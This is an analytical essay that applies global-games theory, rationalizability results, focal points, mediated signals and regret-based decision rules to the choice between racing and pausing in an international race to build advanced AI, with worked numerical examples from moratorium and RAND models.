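In a global game, each player has a slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs and cannot see the other's estimate. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) proved that this small uncertainty can leave only one outcome in games with two players and two choices. As the errors shrink towards zero, players who rule out bad choices step by step end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium, even though the same game has two equilibria when the payoffs are common knowledge.

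In the moratorium model, Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of uncontrolled AI, C, as a fact that both states know, and they suggest that later work should give each state its own belief about it. Suppose two level states have their own estimates of C and each acts as if its estimate were correct, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of 0.2, and each state initially considered all values of C equally likely. A state then races if its estimate is below 1.59 and pauses if its estimate is above 8.86, whatever it expects its rival to do.

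A state with an estimate of 1.7 would pause only if it thought its rival at least 94% likely to pause. But there is a 29% chance that the rival's estimate is below 1.59, which would make it certain to race, so the state races. The same reasoning applies to every estimate up to about 1.82. Since rivals with estimates up to 1.82 are then certain to race, the racing range extends to 1.98, then to 2.11, and so on. At the other end, a state with an estimate of 8.5 would pause if it thought its rival just 1.2% likely to pause. There is a 3.4% chance that the rival's estimate is above 8.86, which would make it certain to pause, so the state pauses. The pausing range then extends down to 8.43, then to 8.04, and so on.

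The two ranges meet at a C of about 2.92. A state whose estimate is exactly at the meeting point thinks its rival is as likely to be above it as below it, so it expects a pause with a probability of one half. Pausing and racing are then equally good when

0.5 + (0.182 − 0.123C) = (0.695 − 0.123C) + (0.425 − 0.15C)

The left side adds the payoff from pausing when the rival pauses to the payoff from pausing when the rival races. The right side does the same for racing. The solution is 2.92, calculated here from the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, who do not give the figure.

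A government could reach the same answer without working through the whole chain of reasoning. Morris and Shin (2000) point out in *Global Games* that a player can estimate the payoffs, assume that the other side is equally likely to do either thing, and choose the better option. This is the strongest form of the claim that private beliefs do not matter, because the rule uses no information about the rival.

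The argument often selects a bad outcome. When C is 2.5, it selects joint racing, which gives each state 0.05, even though joint pausing is stable and gives each 0.5. Exchanging estimates would not reliably solve this, because Morris and Shin find that Aumann's problem with cheap talk arises here too.

The result also applies when one state is ahead. At the meeting point, the two states' chances of facing a pausing rival add up to 100%, so both states pause if their critical beliefs add up to less than 100%. With a gap of 0.1 and a C of 3, the leader's critical belief is 17% and the laggard's is 86%. These add up to 103%, so both race. They switch to pausing at a C of about 3.04, which is slightly higher than for level states.

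### Why the argument fails in the RAND model

The chain of reasoning can start only if racing is dominant at one end of the range of estimates and restraint is dominant at the other, and each state thinks its rival might hold one of these estimates. The moratorium model has estimates of both kinds. In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, racing is dominant when the cost c is below m, but restraint is never dominant, because a country facing a racing rival always gains m by racing too.

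The reasoning therefore works only upward from low estimates of c. With m at 2, a country whose estimate is below 2 races. This leads countries with slightly higher estimates to race too, and the range of estimates that lead to racing grows until it reaches 4, where the critical belief m/c is one half. The argument stops above 4 because no countries are certain to hold back and so reassure the rest. Holding back is reasonable there if the rival will too, but racing is also reasonable. In this model, private estimates can rule out restraint at moderate levels of danger but cannot rule out a race at any level.

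Abraham and colleagues mention a case in which joint restraint would be the only equilibrium. It requires x to be above one half, which means the careful country is more likely to finish first. They describe this as a reversal of the usual dynamic.

If a second racer added to the danger, that would also supply the missing range of costs, where restraint is dominant. If it raises the cost by a quarter, restraint is dominant when c is above 8, and the global-game argument then selects restraint whenever c is above 3.2. If it raises the cost by only 1%, the threshold for selecting restraint is almost the same, at 3.96, but restraint is dominant only when c is above 200. The argument would then be weak, because it would depend on each country taking seriously the remote possibility that its rival puts the cost at 100 times m.

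The same problem arises in the version of the moratorium model where a pausing state builds nothing. Joint racing is stable there at every value of C, so noise cannot select a pause.

### What the two sides must still agree on

A state in a global game does not know its rival's estimate, but it knows a great deal about how the rival formed it. Morris and Shin assume that the range of possible payoffs and the process that produces errors in the states' estimates are common knowledge, and they acknowledge that this is hard to defend literally. Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025), in *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games*, describe these features of the model as mostly an indirect way of making players unsure what others will do.

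States would also have to agree on the rest of the model. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the switch comes at a C of 1.21 instead of 2.92. If σ is 0.1 but W is 0.7, it comes at 1.74. Suppose two governments both estimate C at 2, but one thinks luck plays a large part in the race (σ = 0.2) and the other thinks it plays a small one (σ = 0.1). If each assumes the other shares its view, the first pauses and the second races.

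Morris, Shin and Yildiz (2016), in *Common belief foundations of global games*, find that players' choices depend mainly on their rank beliefs. A player's rank belief is the probability it gives to its own payoff parameter being higher than its opponent's. When rank beliefs are close to common knowledge, each player has only one reasonable choice. Morris and Yildiz explain in *Crises* that, for the risk-dominant outcome, each side must also think its parameter is equally likely to be the higher or the lower, and both must be certain that they share this view.

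Two governments could easily fail this test, because each might think it takes the danger more seriously than the other does. American officials had some reason to think so after the 2024 talks in Switzerland. Suppose each state thinks there is only a 30% chance that its rival's estimate of C is higher than its own, and both know this. The switch in the moratorium model then rises from 2.92 to about 4.1, or to about 6.4 if the chance is 10%. Both states might estimate C at 4 and still race, because each thinks it is the more worried of the two.

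Better intelligence could also undo the selection of a single equilibrium. In *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (Kuhle and Grafenhofer, 2019), players receive private information about each other's actions as well as about the payoffs. The game has one equilibrium, as in an ordinary global game, when the information about actions is poor, but several when it is precise. A state that can see its rival's data centres clearly may therefore be able to coordinate with it on either outcome. This helps if the two sides can agree on restraint, but payoffs alone would no longer determine which outcome occurs.

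The result for two players and two choices only partly carries over to larger games. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that a single outcome still survives with more players or more options, provided that a higher choice by one player encourages higher choices by the others. But which outcome survives may depend on fine details of the errors. Adding a third state, or a third option between racing and pausing, could make the outcome of the moratorium model depend on those details.

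### When beliefs about beliefs reverse the choice

*A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) shows that the difficulty is more fundamental. It uses an example from the economist Ariel Rubinstein, adapted here with payoffs for an arms race. States A and B each get 4 if both hold back and 1.5 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A state does better by holding back only if it believes the chance that its rival will hold back is above 60%. This critical belief is higher than 50%, so joint racing is risk-dominant.

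At first, B thinks there is a 50% chance that A is a different type of state, for which racing is the dominant strategy. If A is not that type, its computer automatically sends B a message confirming this. B's computer acknowledges the message, A's computer acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on. Each message has a 50% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

Suppose B receives nothing. Either A is the racing type, which had a probability of one half, or A's first message was lost, which had a probability of one quarter. B therefore sees a two-thirds chance that A will race, so it races too. If A sends its message and hears nothing back, it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that B never received it and will race, so A also races. The same argument applies however many messages have arrived. Each state thinks the last message it sent was probably lost, so both race.

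Suppose the only change is that restraint is dominant for the type of state B was worried about at the start, perhaps because that type greatly fears an accident. If B receives no message, it sees a two-thirds chance that A will hold back. That is above 60%, so B holds back as well, and the same chain leads both states to hold back however many messages arrive.

After 20 messages, the two situations look almost identical. In each, both states know that A has the ordinary payoffs, each knows that the other knows, and so on through about 20 levels. An intelligence service that could read all of those levels still could not tell whether the states would race or hold back. The outcome depends on a possibility that both states have ruled out, which matters only because of what each thinks the other thinks, many levels up.

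Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this holds generally. If a choice is reasonable, meaning that it survives the step-by-step elimination, then some nearby set of beliefs makes it the only reasonable choice. Those beliefs can be identical or almost identical to the original ones for as many levels as one likes, and small further changes to them do not alter the result. When a game has two stable outcomes, each is the only reasonable outcome under some nearby set of beliefs.

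This means that a government cannot treat 2.92 as a fact about the payoffs alone, although Carlsson and van Damme's result is correct for the kind of doubt they describe. The figure also depends on an assumption about how beliefs fit together, which no government could check by observing its rival. Anyone who says that a government need not know its rival's private beliefs is therefore assuming that it knows how those beliefs are structured.

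In the example, B initially saw an even chance that A's payoffs were unusual. Kajii and Morris instead require that players were nearly certain of the ordinary payoffs from the outset. Under that requirement, some small doubts can still force the risk-dominant outcome, but none can force the other outcome. Weinstein and Yildiz answer that this requirement makes sense when there was an actual earlier stage at which everyone knew the odds. Rival governments never had such a stage and only have beliefs about each other, so the broader test, which drops the requirement, seems right for them.

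The other reply is that the theorem assumes too much ignorance. It requires that, for each option, players do not rule out payoffs that would make it dominant. *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty* (Penta, 2013) argues that this makes the test needlessly demanding in many settings, because players have some common knowledge about payoffs. In the RAND model, for example, both countries might know that restraint can never be dominant. But this makes matters worse for restraint. Because racing is always the best reply to a race, doubts can still force a race but can never force restraint.

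A long relationship does not remove the problem either. Weinstein and Yildiz's *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games* extends the result to repeated games, where small changes in beliefs can single out any of the many outcomes that repetition makes possible. A grim trigger rule might sustain restraint, but the payoffs do not guarantee that the two sides will use it.

### Making restraint the best choice whatever the rival does

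If restraint becomes a state's dominant strategy, its beliefs about the rival no longer affect its choice. Suppose an agreement imposes a penalty of 2.5 on any state that races in the earlier stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma, with the other payoffs unchanged.

| A state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Racing, stag hunt, no penalty | 3 | 2 |
| Racing, prisoner's dilemma, no penalty | 5 | 2 |
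| Racing, stag hunt, penalty of 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Racing, prisoner's dilemma, penalty of 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

With the penalty, restraint is better in every case, so neither state has to know which game its rival thinks it is playing or what the rival expects. Any penalty above 2 has this effect, so the designers of the agreement need only a rough upper limit on how much a state could gain by racing.

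In the moratorium model, that limit is surprisingly low. For evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a penalty equal to a quarter of the value of a safe win makes pausing dominant at every value of C, including zero, so both governments would pause even if they disagreed completely about the danger of superintelligence. In the RAND model, a penalty slightly larger than m has the same effect at every value of c.

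Changing one state's payoffs may be enough to make both hold back. If A has stag-hunt payoffs and knows that a penalty makes restraint dominant for B, A will hold back even if it faces no penalty itself.

The difficulty is finding someone to impose the penalty. No outside power can fine the United States or China, so the penalty would have to come from the rival, through sanctions or sabotage, or from a state's own laws. Each state must also believe that the penalty will follow. If it sees only a 40% chance of detection and punishment, the penalty has to be above 5 instead of 2. A state then no longer has to judge what its rival expects, but it does have to judge whether the rival would carry out a threat, which can be just as private. Domestic law avoids part of this problem because the rival can read it, but a legislature can repeal it.

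A guarantee can replace a penalty in the stag hunt. If a state that held back alone could count on help or reserves worth more than 2, restraint would be at least as good as racing, whatever the rival did. Nobody would have to pay for the guarantee if both states held back. The guarantee would fail in the prisoner's dilemma because it doesn't reduce the temptation to exploit a rival that holds back.

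Smaller changes can lower the critical belief without making restraint dominant. In the RAND example where first place is worth 10, second place 2 and c is 3, suppose the winner gives the loser benefits worth 2. The prizes become 8 and 4, m falls from 2 to 1, and the critical belief falls from 67% to 33%. A government that could only place the probability of its rival's restraint between 40% and 90% could not have decided before the change. It could now hold back without narrowing that range, provided it trusted the winner to share.

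### Focal points and mediators

Players can settle the choice with what Schelling called a focal point, an outcome that stands out for reasons other than its payoffs. In another of his informal experiments, he asked people how they would meet someone in New York City on an agreed day with no agreed place or time. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon, although one o'clock would have worked equally well. His respondents came from New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains arrive at Grand Central. They succeeded because they shared a background and could count on each other to use it.

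A ban on any AI system that improves itself without human oversight stands out more than a rule allowing a moderate amount of such self-improvement. But governments may find different things obvious. A state that is ahead might consider it natural to freeze capabilities where they are, while one that is behind might think it just as natural that both should have the same limit. They would then fail to coordinate even though each was following a focal point. A government can therefore use a focal point without knowing its rival's payoffs or plans, but it needs a reliable belief about what the rival finds obvious. Governments can create that belief in advance by naming the rule in public and repeating it.

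A mediator can supply a cue where none exists. Aumann showed in 1974 that players who respond to signals from a common source can reach equilibria they could not reach by choosing independently. Suppose an arms race has the form of chicken. Each state gets 6 if both hold back and 0 if both race, and a state that races alone gets 7 while its rival gets 2. A mediator picks with equal probability among the three outcomes in which at least one state holds back, and tells each state only its own part. A state told to hold back thinks its rival is equally likely to have been told to hold back or to race. If the rival obeys, the state expects 4 from holding back and 3.5 from racing, so it holds back. A state told to race knows that its rival was told to hold back, so it races and gets 7 instead of 6. Each state gets 5 on average.

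In a stag hunt the mediator's task looks simpler because it can tell both states to hold back, though both states ignoring the mediator is also an equilibrium. With a critical belief of two thirds, a state should follow the instruction only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, no recommendation would persuade a self-interested state to hold back.

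Public signals have an advantage over private advice. Morris and Shin explain that when people want to match what others do, an announcement tells them both the facts and what everyone else has just heard. They cite a study of television advertising during the Super Bowl, the American football final. Makers of products that people want to use because others do, such as a type of computer or beer, paid a premium for the huge shared audience, while makers of batteries did not.

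Their method shows roughly how much a joint scientific report on C could affect two level states in the moratorium model. Suppose the report's typical error is 1 and each state's private estimate has a typical error of one third. Each state then gives its own estimate a weight of 90% and the report a weight of 10%. If both have a private estimate of 3, a report that puts C at 2 lowers their best estimate to 2.9, and a report that puts it at 4 raises it to 3.1. But a state pauses only if its best estimate is at least 3.9 after the lower report, or at least 2.4 after the higher one. The states therefore race after the lower report and pause after the higher one, although their best estimates of the danger differ by only 0.2 between the two cases.

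Alarming figures would encourage a pause only if both sides accepted the report as an honest estimate, so a report from a panel that both had appointed would be more likely to have this effect than one published by a government that wants a pause. A more accurate report would not necessarily make the outcome more predictable. Once the report's typical error in this example falls below about 0.9, both outcomes can again be stable after some reports, and the states then need a focal point to choose between them.

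Central banks face the same issue when they decide what to tell depositors. Anand and König (2026), in *Multiple equilibria?*, recommend that policymakers use global games to judge when disclosure rules or emergency lending would make a financial system more stable. They stress that fragility depends on the structure of information and beliefs as well as on weak fundamentals. Banking regulators can learn about that structure from many past crises, but states have no earlier race to superintelligence to study.

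### Planning for the worst case or for the least regret

A state could also use a rule that needs no probabilities. One is to plan for the worst case, which means racing in every stag hunt. Another is the least-regret rule. For each option, the state works out how far its payoff could fall short of the best it could have got had it known the rival's choice, and it picks the option with the smallest maximum shortfall. The two rules can lead to different choices. In the RAND model with m = 2 and c = 5, the payoffs are as follows.

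| Choice | Rival holds back | Rival races | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 6 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Racing | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A state that holds back while its rival races gets −1 when racing would have given it 1, so its regret is 2. A state that races while its rival holds back gets 3 when holding back would have given it 6, so its regret is 3. The least-regret rule therefore selects restraint. The worst-case rule selects racing, because the lowest payoff from racing is 1 and the lowest from restraint is −1.

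In the moratorium model, the choice under the worst-case rule depends on how severe a catastrophe the state is willing to consider. If it considers values of C up to 5, racing has the better worst case. If it considers values up to 20, the worst result is −2.27 for pausing and −2.58 for racing, so a cautious state pauses. Two equally cautious governments can therefore make opposite choices because they disagree about which disasters to consider.

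With two options, the least-regret rule gives the same answer as assuming even odds. It selects restraint when R − T exceeds P − S, or equivalently when the critical belief is below one half. For level states, the choice switches at 2.92 again in the moratorium model and at 2m in the RAND model. A state that is unsure about c can apply the rule to a range. If it thinks c is between 1 and 8, its largest regret is 6 from racing and 2 from restraint, so it chooses restraint. Only the upper end of the range affects the choice here.

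A state can apply either rule without knowing what its rival believes, but the result still depends on the rival. Suppose c is 5, A uses the least-regret rule and B uses the worst-case rule. A holds back and B races, so A gets −1 and B gets 3, when joint restraint would have given each of them 6. A followed its rule correctly and still got the worst result in the table. To avoid this, it would have had to know which rule B was using.

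### Can states choose a target without this knowledge?

The best argument that negotiators can choose an outcome without knowing the rival's beliefs is that choosing a target is different from predicting what will happen. They can see that joint restraint would be better for both sides than a race without knowing what Beijing or Washington expects. They can then design an agreement for the most tempted rival they consider plausible. If the penalties and monitoring are strong enough to deter that rival, they will also deter any less tempted one, whatever its private views. If negotiators cannot change the payoffs that much, the even-odds test gives a default that requires no intelligence about the rival. Global games and the least-regret rule lead to the same threshold through different reasoning, which is encouraging.

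One objection to this is that the payoffs are partly private beliefs. C and c stand for what each government thinks about the danger, and m for what it thinks a lead is worth. A negotiator who does not know these values cannot be sure that joint restraint is an equilibrium, because a rival that believes c is less than m will race whatever it has signed, unless something punishes it. Even when both sides have stag-hunt payoffs, Weinstein and Yildiz show that nearly identical beliefs can lead to opposite outcomes. Laboratory evidence also casts doubt on the default. People in one set of stag hunts cooperated even when racing was risk-dominant, while those in the technology race raced just as often when restraint was risk-dominant.

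The argument for holding back is stronger under a binding agreement than for a state acting alone. An agreement can include penalties so large that the rival's expectations no longer matter, if both governments believe that someone will enforce them. A state that holds back before such an agreement exists has only its own estimate of what the rival will do. If the critical belief is two thirds, a state that thinks its rival is 70% likely to follow would hold back, but it would get the worst payoff in the game if the rival did not.
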